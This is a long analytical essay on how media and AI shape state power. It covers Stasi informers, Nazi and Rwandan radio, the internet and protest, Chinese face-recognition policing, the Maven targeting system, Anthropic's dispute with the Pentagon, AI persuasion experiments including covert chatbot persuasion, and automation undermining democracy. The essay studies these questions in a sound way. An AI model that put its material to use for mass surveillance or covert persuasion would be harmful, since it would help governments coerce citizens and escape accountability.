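East Germany's Stasi got much of its information from ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured the effects of this spying after Germany reunified in 1990.

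Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of Stasi district borders, using the density of informers in the rest of each county's district as an instrumental variable. East Germany's central government made almost all policy for the whole country, but each Stasi district office decided how intensively to spy on its own territory. Neighboring counties could therefore be alike in most respects and still have different numbers of informers.

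The results are in standard deviations, which measure how far cases typically lie from the average. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which was over a third of the average density, reduced people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the range to about the 46th percentile. It also lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in heavily watched counties were less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote.

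The district borders were not random. Officials wanted to group certain industries together, but they often failed because of conflicting aims and last-minute changes. The effects were larger at borders that cut through a former province, where people on both sides shared a history, which is reassuring.

Distrust should make it harder to organize against a government, because anyone who proposes a protest may be talking to an informer. The East German regime still fell in 1989 despite its many informers. Lichter and colleagues can't show how many protests distrust prevented, because they measured trust after the Stasi had gone.

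### One voice to many listeners

Radio lets a government speak to people without learning anything about them. Germany is an unusually good place to test its effects because control of the same network changed hands within a few years. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) divides the network's early history into three periods. Until 1929, the stations carried almost no politics. From then until January 1933, they favored the democratic Weimar Republic's governments and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933, the Nazis took over the broadcasts. Nazi officials had spoken on the radio four times in the previous ten years, but they spoke 28 times in the five weeks before the March election.

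Adena and colleagues calculated radio signal strength in 958 districts from the terrain and each transmitter's position and power, then compared changes in the Nazi vote in places with better and worse reception. The Nazis won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930 and would have won an estimated 22.3% without radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9% and would have won an estimated 41.0% without it. Radio therefore accounted for about a quarter of their gain since November 1932.

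Reception had no such effect before the stations began broadcasting political news, which makes it less likely that the effect came from other differences between places with good and poor signals. The Nazis arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings during the 1933 campaign, but this would distort the estimate only if the violence varied with reception.

Hitler gained control of the radio by becoming chancellor, so radio propaganda can't explain how he got the job. In 1932, the governments before his had put the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily government hour. Ministers wanted to keep extremists off the air, but their changes made it easier for Hitler to take over the whole system once he was in office.

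In the later 1930s, Nazi broadcasts led to more deportations of Jews, many of which followed denunciations by neighbors, and to more anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. The effect was greatest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether people there had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. Where anti-Semitism had historically been low, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. Listeners who already disagreed with the message may have thought worse of the regime for sending it.

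In 1994, Rwanda's government used radio to get its supporters to act together. The station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and made it clear that the authorities would not punish the killers. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared villages that received the signal with villages where hills blocked it. He measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted for violence during the genocide, roughly 509,000 in total.

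An increase of one standard deviation in a village's radio coverage raised participation by 12–13%. He attributes about 51,000 participants nationwide, or 10% of the total, to the station. Coverage within a village added about 6,000 militia members to the violence, while coverage in neighboring villages added about 16,000, probably because local leaders who had heard the broadcasts went out and recruited in person. Reception of another station that did not call for genocide had no effect.

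The political scientist Scott Straus has argued that the broadcasts mattered only because they were part of wider violence. As Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out, comparing villages can't refute this, since they were all in the same country during the same war. The 10% is also a share of participants, not deaths, and the militias probably did most of the killing.

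### News the government does not control

The internet makes it harder for a government to be people's only source of information. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) studies the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing and video. It combines coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, and compares regions of the same country that got 3G at different times.

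In an average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade. This reduced the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from a typical level of 51%. If the effect is proportional, going from no coverage to full coverage would reduce confidence by about 6 points. Confidence in the local police did not change, as we would expect if people could already judge the police for themselves.

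Companies might have built networks first in places where opinion was already changing. Guriev and colleagues therefore also used the frequency of lightning strikes as an instrumental variable, because strikes damage equipment and slow construction. The results were similar.

Confidence in government fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell most where the government controlled newspapers and television but not the internet. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from people learning how their government behaves. After real corruption scandals, the belief that the government was corrupt grew more in regions with 3G than elsewhere.

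Elected governments also lost support. In 33 European democracies, the expansion of 3G reduced incumbent parties' vote share by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been learning about corruption, any opposition party should have benefited, so something about the medium or its content must have favored populists, though Guriev and colleagues could not determine what.

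In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether people in a censored country would read foreign news if they could. In a randomized experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, they gave some of the students 18 months of free access to software that bypasses censorship. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites.

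Some students also received small rewards for visiting Western news sites over four months. They kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. They knew more about events that the Chinese media censored, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. On an index of all these outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. They became more likely to plan to leave China for graduate school, but no more likely to plan to protest.

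Modest rewards were enough to change students' habits, so fear of punishment is unlikely to be the main reason that those with the software ignored foreign news. They seem to have underestimated what they were missing. News also spread slowly between students. When a student who read foreign news learned of a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

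Chen and Yang used these results to simulate what would happen if many more students had access. Access alone would barely weaken censorship, but if every student also got the encouragement, enough would start reading censored news for it to reach the whole student population. A government can therefore tolerate censorship that people can get around, as long as few are curious about what it blocks. The tools for getting around it cost between nothing and $25 a month, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought them.

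### Talking to one another

People can be well informed about a bad government and still do nothing, because they don't know who would join them. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) tested whether VK, Russia's largest social network, helped people organize the protests against election fraud in December 2011. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly students there. Their friends and relatives at home joined next, so VK spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university when Durov was there. Enikolopov and colleagues used the number of these students from each of 625 cities as an instrumental variable for VK use, controlling for the numbers in earlier and later years.

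They estimated that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. But VK also increased the vote for the government in 2008, 2011 and 2012, so it can't have caused protests by turning people in general against the government. It seems to have helped people who were already angry arrange a time and place to protest. In line with this, the effect was greater in larger cities, and among those, cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, even though people discussed the fraud on both.

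These estimates warrant caution. In *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023), Enikolopov and colleagues reported that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 cities when calculating distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the correct distances, the number of students hardly predicted VK use. The F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, fell from about 11 to 0.7; researchers often want at least 10.

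A weak instrument can make an estimate meaningless. In the earlier example of the radio station and the hills, the estimate was 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points. If a signal had raised listening by only 1 percentage point instead of 40, the estimate would have been 4 ÷ 0.01 = 400 points, which is impossible. A small error in measuring listening would also have changed the estimate greatly.

Enikolopov and colleagues attribute the original method's failure to the almost perfect correlation between the two corrected distances, which makes their effects hard to separate. They got results close to the original ones when they used only one of the distances. They prefer driving distances because, they argue, most students traveled by road. This is sensible, but they chose it after the original method had failed. Cities that sent more students in Durov's years had more protests even with the corrected coordinates,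 so VK probably helped protesters, though the size of the effect is less certain than it first appeared.

Guriev and colleagues report that Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that basic mobile phones, an older technology, also made protests in Africa more likely during economic downturns. Yet such phones did not reduce approval of governments in the worldwide data. A small group may need only messages to organize a protest, while changing the opinion of a whole population takes news and pictures.

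Governments can try to stop a protest before it starts or use force once people are on the streets. In March 2011 Zimbabwe's authorities deployed riot police and arrested organizers ahead of a planned march, and it did not take place. In August 2018 soldiers there fired on crowds after a disputed election. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2022), in *Surveillance of Repression*, call the first approach prevention and the second suppression. Prevention is hard to measure because, when it works, there is no protest to record. They reasoned that a government intent on prevention will block any protest it can see coming, so the protests that do occur will be surprises. They then used a risk-management company's security alerts from 2010 to 2019 to find the countries and months in which someone had warned of a protest in advance.

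When higher export prices gave governments more revenue, prevention increased but suppression did not. Foreign sanctions tended to follow suppression, not prevention. If surveillance becomes cheaper, governments may therefore use more prevention, the kind of repression that other countries are less likely to punish. The index counts a month without protests as prevention, so a contented country could look repressive. However, the link with export prices remained when Andirin and colleagues controlled for whether any protest had occurred.

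### Liberation or control

Around 2010, optimists called the internet and social media "liberation technology" because they let people expose corruption and organize against dictators. The writer Evgeny Morozov warned in 2011 that these technologies would also make propaganda and surveillance easier. Opinion later grew more pessimistic, and FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) describes how "disinformation technology" became the new label.

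Faster internet access reduced confidence in government most where the government controlled the other media, but did not reduce it where the government censored the internet. VK led to protests, but the Beijing students did not read the news as soon as they could. The internet therefore neither frees people by its nature nor always strengthens autocrats. Morozov's warning about surveillance is harder to judge from these studies, because the Stasi relied on human informers and none of the internet studies measured what governments learned by watching people online. None of the studies covers facial recognition or persuasion by AI.

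Who controls the medium explains many of the results. German radio hurt the Nazis when their opponents ran it and helped them a few weeks after they took over. But VK increased both protests and votes for the government while the same company was running it, so control can't explain everything. It also matters whether a technology broadcasts one speaker's message or lets people talk to one another. Broadcasting helps a ruler if he is the speaker, but letting people talk to one another can help his opponents organize even when most of what people write is friendly to him.

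Information technology therefore has no fixed political effect, but some kinds are easier for a government to control than others. A government can seize a few transmitters more easily than it can control a social network with millions of authors, though it can put pressure on the network's owners. Durov left VK in 2014, saying that allies of Vladimir Putin had taken control of it.

### From districts to regimes

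Because these studies compare places or people within the same country, they miss anything that affects everyone at once. Suppose government radio raises support for a ruler by 10 points everywhere, because people without a radio hear the news from neighbors, and by another 3 points where reception is good. Comparing places with good and poor reception would show an effect of 3 points, although the broadcasts raised support by 13 points where reception was good and 10 where it was poor. Such a comparison can also overstate the effect. If the broadcasts frighten the opposition into uniting across the country, the ruler could lose support overall while still doing better where the signal is strong.

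Small effects on individuals don't add up to a change of regime in any simple way either. A shift of 3 points could decide a close election but make no difference to a secure dictator. Protests may have to reach a certain size before soldiers hesitate, and an average over 625 cities can't show what that size is. The Russian protests of 2011 were the largest in years, but Putin won the presidential election the following March.

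Most of the studies also cover only a few years, and an effect measured before the government reacts may not last. A government that sees a network helping its opponents can block it, buy it or flood it with its own messages. Chen and Yang's experiment did not test how the government would react, since the authorities had little reason to respond to 1,800 students. They expected the government to come under pressure to tighten its censorship if many more people became interested in foreign news.

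## How governments use AI for coercion and persuasion today

A country of 60 million people would need a million watchers to match the Stasi's ratio of watchers to inhabitants. Cameras, face recognition, linked records and language models can now do much of this work, so watching a population increasingly depends on computing rather than labor.

### From watchers to computers

Face-recognition software finds a face in a camera image and converts it into a list of numbers. Engineers train it so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The computer then compares the new list with those from identity photographs and reports a match if two are similar enough, without an officer having to know the face or watch the screen.

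Identifying a person is more useful to police when it leads to other records about them. In 1998 China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that connects police databases across the country. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (2020), by the political scientist Xu Xu, describes how its first phase worked. Local databases held each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household, and a separate list named people whom officials considered a threat to stability. Hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports had identity scanners. If a petitioner on the list booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

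Language models can extend this to what people write. Suppose a million people each write 1,000 words a day. Reading everything would take about 8,300 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million words, a language model could read it all for $1,000 a day. It can also follow the meaning of a message, so avoiding forbidden words gives less protection than it does against a keyword filter.

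Mistakes by recognition software still create work for police. Suppose police want to find 1,000 people in a city of 10 million, and the software checks everyone once. If it recognizes 99% of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it produces 990 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Officers then have to check every alert, unless their government tolerates wrongful arrests, and they have to make the arrests in either case.

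### Surveillance and arrests in China

Xu argues that better information changes how a dictator keeps order. A large protest needs committed organizers and moderate people who will join them. A ruler who can't tell the two apart can give everyone welfare to keep the moderates at home. With better information, the ruler can identify the organizers and jail them instead.

Suppose a county has 100 organizers. Satisfying the moderates with welfare costs $2 million, and each arrest costs $5,000. If one in 10 arrests catches an organizer, catching all 100 takes 1,000 arrests and costs $5 million, so welfare is cheaper. If half do, it takes 200 arrests and costs $1 million. In this example, the ruler switches to repression once more than a quarter of arrests catch an organizer.

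To test the theory, Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received parts of the Golden Shield. After the first phase, spending on public security was 11.6% higher than it would otherwise have been, or 3.6% higher by a more cautious method that accounts for each county's spending the year before. The second phase added street cameras, and counties that piloted them had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where there was more surveillance.

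The prisoner numbers are small, about one recorded case a year for every eight counties, but the two groups of counties had almost identical trends before the cameras arrived. Their numbers converged again by 2017. Xu couldn't tell whether the police had arrested most of the dissidents by then or the dissidents had learned to hide.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, cheaper repression leads an elite to withhold the vote from everyone else. Xu's results suggest that cheaper repression may also lead a dictatorship to give its people less, even when nobody is threatening revolution.

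### Face recognition and protest

Xu's study is mainly about databases and cameras. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether face recognition itself prevents unrest. They searched nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with face-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers matched the contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news organizations reported between 2014 and 2020.

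Police bought more of the technology after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest, or about 18 events in three months, led police to buy 0.2 standard deviations more in the next three months. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Police might have already been buying in anticipation of unrest, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather as an instrumental variable. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, thunder or rain affected whether others protested locally. The estimated effect was larger with this method.

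It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how strongly places reacted to weather that favored protest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI that local police had already bought reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter. The estimate is not very precise, and in two of the four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Where police had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was half or more. Cameras without AI had no such effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect either, so a general interest in new technology is unlikely to explain the result.

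A year after police departments bought face recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI reduces the number of people a ruler needs, although it covers only new recruits, not the size of the whole force.

The purchases also helped the industry. Companies that won a first security contract in a place with recent unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a possible cycle in which a regime that fears protest buys AI, the purchases lead to better AI, and the better AI protects the regime. This runs against the old expectation that autocracies discourage innovation because inventors fear losing what they make.

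The study has two weaknesses. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in each place isn't random, so some unmeasured difference between places could explain part of the effect. Protesters may also have moved from closely watched cities to others nearby, in which case comparing places would overstate how much protest the technology prevented nationally. Beraja and colleagues add that they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

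The political scientist Minxin Pei gives the technology even less credit, arguing in *The Sentinel State* that China's political control owes less to face recognition than to the people who work for its surveillance state (discussed with him in Cheung, *Surveillance State*, 2024). His argument is compatible with a fall in police hiring. An alert about a train ticket is useless unless an officer is there to meet the passenger, and China already had an organization that could send one. A government without such an organization might get much less from the same software.

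### Deterrence, habit and trust

Research since then has tried to separate the ways surveillance might work. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, argues that earlier studies reached conflicting results partly because they treated digital surveillance as a single thing. Visible cameras may deter people from protesting, or may just lead them to protest where there are no cameras. Algorithms identify particular people, which lets the authorities intervene before they protest. This distinction fits the finding that Chinese police got no benefit from cameras until they had software to go with them.

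Fear of being watched may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that pervasive monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with.

Stasi informers left behind distrust that outlasted the regime, but cameras may not. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu reports an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance was less likely to damage their trust in one another or their view of the regime. If this is true outside universities, digital surveillance has a political advantage for a ruler as well as a financial one, since it deters opponents without giving everyone else as much reason to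 resent him.

### The same tools in democracies

There is no study of democracies comparable to the Chinese ones, with a measured effect on protest. The nearest thing is a comparison of how governments of different kinds build and run their systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced six from the first idea to current use:

| Country | System | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
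| United States | Flock Safety | Reads license plates for police |
| United Kingdom | Live facial recognition vans | Scan passersby for people on police lists |
| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck | Scored welfare applications in Amsterdam |
| Israel | Lavender | Marks suspected militants for the army |
| China | Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Flags people for police in Xinjiang |
| Russia | Sfera | Recognizes faces in the Moscow metro |

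Researchers expected the features that make abuse possible to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both. Officials used data for policing that people had given for ordinary administration. Laws didn't deter misuse, and staff often failed to check the software's output as they were supposed to. Some systems recorded traits that identified vulnerable groups. Security agencies that ran a centralized system often faced no formal oversight, and when a system was split among companies and local offices, each could say the others were responsible.

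Sania and colleagues chose systems that already belonged to a worrying category, and they didn't measure how much harm each one did. Their study therefore shows that democracies have acquired similar tools, but not that democracies use them in the same way. Amsterdam, for example, abandoned its welfare software after a pilot found that it was still biased, whereas Uyghurs in Xinjiang have no city council that might vote to switch off the police platform.

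A gap in American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations from commercial sources without a warrant. This mattered less when an analyst needed days to piece together one person's life. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that AI can do it for everyone automatically. He was explaining why Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for this kind of surveillance.

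### Maven and the school in Minab

That dispute reached its peak just as the United States was entering a war in which it would use AI to help choose targets. The US military's Maven system, which Palantir supplies, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen, picks out possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

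One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings, so outsiders could not tell how much each cause contributed. The causes may also have combined. For example, if the database still listed a building under its former use, the software could have worked as intended and passed the error on faster than people could catch it.

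Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The military also says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The value of this human decision depends on how much time and information people have to make it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many people can work at once, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. But rechecking each target for an hour would require 125 people working one eight-hour shift each, and they would need sources other than the database they were checking. An officer who approves a list without these checks is formally responsible for it but can do little to find its mistakes.

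Speed also matters for political control, because someone who approves entries on a screen has less opportunity to recognize that an order is wrong, let alone refuse it. The tank crews who stopped in Manila in 1986, by contrast, could see the civilians in front of them. Crews still launched the weapons when Maven was used, but the system may reduce the number of people who understand what they are being asked to do. The campaign was against a foreign enemy, however, so it gives no direct evidence of how troops would behave if their government used such a system against its own citizens.

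### Who sets the limits

Defense and intelligence agencies in the United States had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts of their quarrel with the company. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

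Amodei objected to the second use, fully autonomous weapons, mainly because he said current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*, 2026).

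Even if both sides opposed these uses, they failed to agree partly because they disagreed about the law. Parnell treated mass surveillance as already illegal, while Amodei thought that buying people's records in bulk was legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. They also disagreed about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but claimed the right to decide what his company would sell.

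On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on February 27, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk in early March.

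Two courts have since reached opposite results under two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage anything. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate order. The second law covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also thought the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

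The majority's reasoning matters more for political control than the result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government feared people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. The evidence included an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, since the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

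Commanders have always worried that soldiers might refuse an order, and in this case the worry extended to software. But Anthropic's limits fell short of a veto, because they existed only in its contract. Judge Lin's order records that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the military used Claude. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI also had contracts with the Pentagon. A supplier that is easy to replace has little leverage, like an easily replaced supporter in selectorate theory.

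But the Pentagon did not replace Claude immediately. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. A company's refusal would matter much more if it had the only model good enough for the task. That would create a different danger, because company executives are also unelected.

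Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, concluded that neither side should settle this by contract. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he blamed Congress for leaving Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies". His argument is persuasive because a statute would bind every supplier and agency, while a contract binds only the company that insists on it, and the government can buy from another.

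### Persuasion by conversation

Coercion is expensive even when surveillance is automated, so rulers would often prefer to persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI changed people's minds more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion, because people can say they have changed their minds just to please a researcher, while donating costs them money.

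Canvassers were scarce as well as less effective. One person who has six conversations an hour would need more than 80 years of full-time work to reach a million people. Software can hold those conversations at the same time and, unlike radio, answer each person's objections. A government that controlled such a system would have roughly the reach of the Nazi broadcasts and could argue with each person about as well as a debate champion.

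People would still have to want to talk to a chatbot for it to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

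This is reassuring about the common fear that an assistant people use for recipes and homework could quietly change their politics, but less reassuring about open propaganda. Suppose a government could either use the covert method on everyone, shifting average opinion by 1 point, or get some people to have one open conversation, shifting each of them by 21 points. The open method has the larger total effect if more than about 5% of the population takes part (1 ÷ 21). A state could reach that share by putting the conversation in schools, workplaces or the app people use to claim benefits.

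The 21-point figure probably overstates what the state would achieve. People who agree to take part in an experiment are willing to listen, and the effect may fade or be countered by opposing arguments. In a democracy the opposition can use the same technology, and although a dictator can prevent that, his audience knows who is speaking. Anti-Semitic broadcasts backfired in German towns where people disliked the message, and a government chatbot might do the same among people who already distrust the government. It is also easier to persuade people about an economic policy than about the ruler's own record, because a chatbot can't argue away what they have experienced themselves, such as standing in line for bread.

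Chatbots could also show a dictator what people think, because users can reply to a chatbot but not to a radio broadcast. A government that could read those replies would learn who remained unconvinced and why. If people realized this and started saying what the government wanted to hear, the ruler would again face the dictator's dilemma of not knowing what they really thought.

### Uprisings since 2025

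AI has not yet made protest hopeless, since crowds brought down two governments within about five weeks of each other in 2025.

In early September Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, because they had not registered with it. Young people had been using the platforms to share pictures of politicians' children living in luxury. On September 8 police in Kathmandu fired on protesters, and at least 19 people died. The government lifted the block that night, but the next day crowds set fire to parliament and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. Thousands of people then used Discord, a chat service, to discuss who should lead an interim government. They favored Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who took office on September 12.

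In Nepal, technology helped the protesters more than the government. Social media spread their grievance, and Discord let their leaderless movement reach a decision. The government's attempt to shut down the platforms backfired by giving people who had ignored politics a reason to protest in the street.

Starting on September 25, young people in Madagascar used social media to organize protests against water and power cuts, but soldiers decided the outcome. Security forces first fired tear gas and bullets at the protesters. On October 11, soldiers from CAPSAT, an elite army unit, announced that they would not shoot at protesters and joined them in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country, and on October 14 the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power as military ruler. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

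Iran's government survived a larger uprising. Protests over the collapse of the currency began in Tehran in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On January 8, 2026 the authorities cut off almost all internet access, and over the next few days security forces shot large numbers of protesters. The government counted more than 3,000 dead, and human rights groups gave higher figures. Some people got videos out through smuggled satellite terminals, but the protests had subsided before the war began.

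Iran had better weapons and far more extensive surveillance than Nepal or Madagascar, but its surveillance did not stop people from filling the streets, so its case supports the pessimists less than it may seem to. In Andirin and colleagues' terms, prevention failed and the government fell back on suppression, which depended on thousands of armed men willing to kill. The blackout also weakened the government's surveillance by stopping people from sending messages it could have read.

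The three cases differ most clearly in how the security forces behaved. In Madagascar a crucial unit refused to shoot. In Nepal the police shot, but the army did not try to keep Oli in office. In Iran the forces obeyed. AI was not the main reason any of the three governments fell or survived.

These cases show that protest can succeed in some places, but not how often it does. Nepal was a democracy and Madagascar was poor, so neither case shows what happens when people rise up against a government equipped like China's. The Chinese weather study is better evidence about uprisings that surveillance prevents, and it found that police AI reduced unrest but did not end it.

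## Predictions about government once machines can replace soldiers and workers

The governments of Nepal, Madagascar and Iran all depended on armed men who could refuse to fight. Transformative AI might free a government from needing soldiers, workers and taxpayers. No government has been in that position, so predictions rely on theories of why democracy spread and on earlier cases in which powerful people stopped needing others' labor.

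### The valley of democracy

Besides his base-rate argument, Garfinkel gave a causal reason to expect democracy to recede. He thought the conditions that suit it arise between industrialization and widespread automation. The reasoning comes from Acemoglu and Robinson. In a farming society, the elite's wealth is mostly land, which peasants can divide among themselves without losing much output. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefit from tax-funded schools, because they need educated workers. Industrial elites therefore had less to fear from voters than landowners did. Denying people the vote also became more dangerous, since workers had crowded into cities, armies depended on them, and unrest in one place could interrupt a long chain of suppliers.

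Under full automation, strikes and draft resistance would no longer achieve anything, and governments could use machines to put down revolts. If most people lived on welfare and a few lived on investments, voters would have strong reason to demand radical redistribution, and the rich would gain nothing from paying for schools. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

| Step | What supports it |
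|---|---|
| 1. Industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landowners had | Historical evidence, including the finding that unequal landownership hindered democratization |
| 2. Industrial elites had more to fear from refusing people the vote | Mixed historical evidence, since many transitions involved no open conflict between elites and masses |
| 3. Machines will be able to do almost all work, including that of soldiers and police | Extrapolation from progress in AI |
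| 4. People whose labor nobody needs will be unable to put pressure on an elite | Extrapolation, with some support from the effect of police AI on protest in China |
| 5. The rich will have more to lose from democracy | Extrapolation from a model in which inequality makes repression more attractive |
| 6. Existing democracies will not survive these changes | Extrapolation, with some evidence against it |
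| Conclusion: democracy will probably recede | Only as strong as steps 3 to 6 |

Garfinkel didn't state the sixth step separately, but the argument depends on it. His claim that democracy could hardly grow outside the valley is about new democracies. Established democracies have parties, courts and habits that may outlast the conditions that produced them, as voting rights in Britain and the United States outlasted conscription. He also warned against trusting any theory of democratization too far, though he said he would bet against democracy if he had to.

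Von Knebel makes a parallel argument and also asks why democracies lasted once they existed. He finds in the research that democracies have tended to grow richer, win more of their wars and make better use of information. One estimate he cites is that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20%. The evidence on innovation is less consistent. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found autocracies less innovative, but other studies found no link. Democracies may win more wars partly because they choose them more carefully.

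Von Knebel expects automation to weaken all three advantages. He thinks the information advantage is the most likely to disappear because, as Harari argued, AI could let a central authority handle the amounts of data that Soviet planners could not. His prediction about innovation is weaker, because it rests mainly on the lack of an obvious reason for democracies to be better at it once AI does the research. He adds that if autonomous weapons spread beyond governments in the next two decades, rulers might still have to appease the public, although terrorists would have the weapons too.

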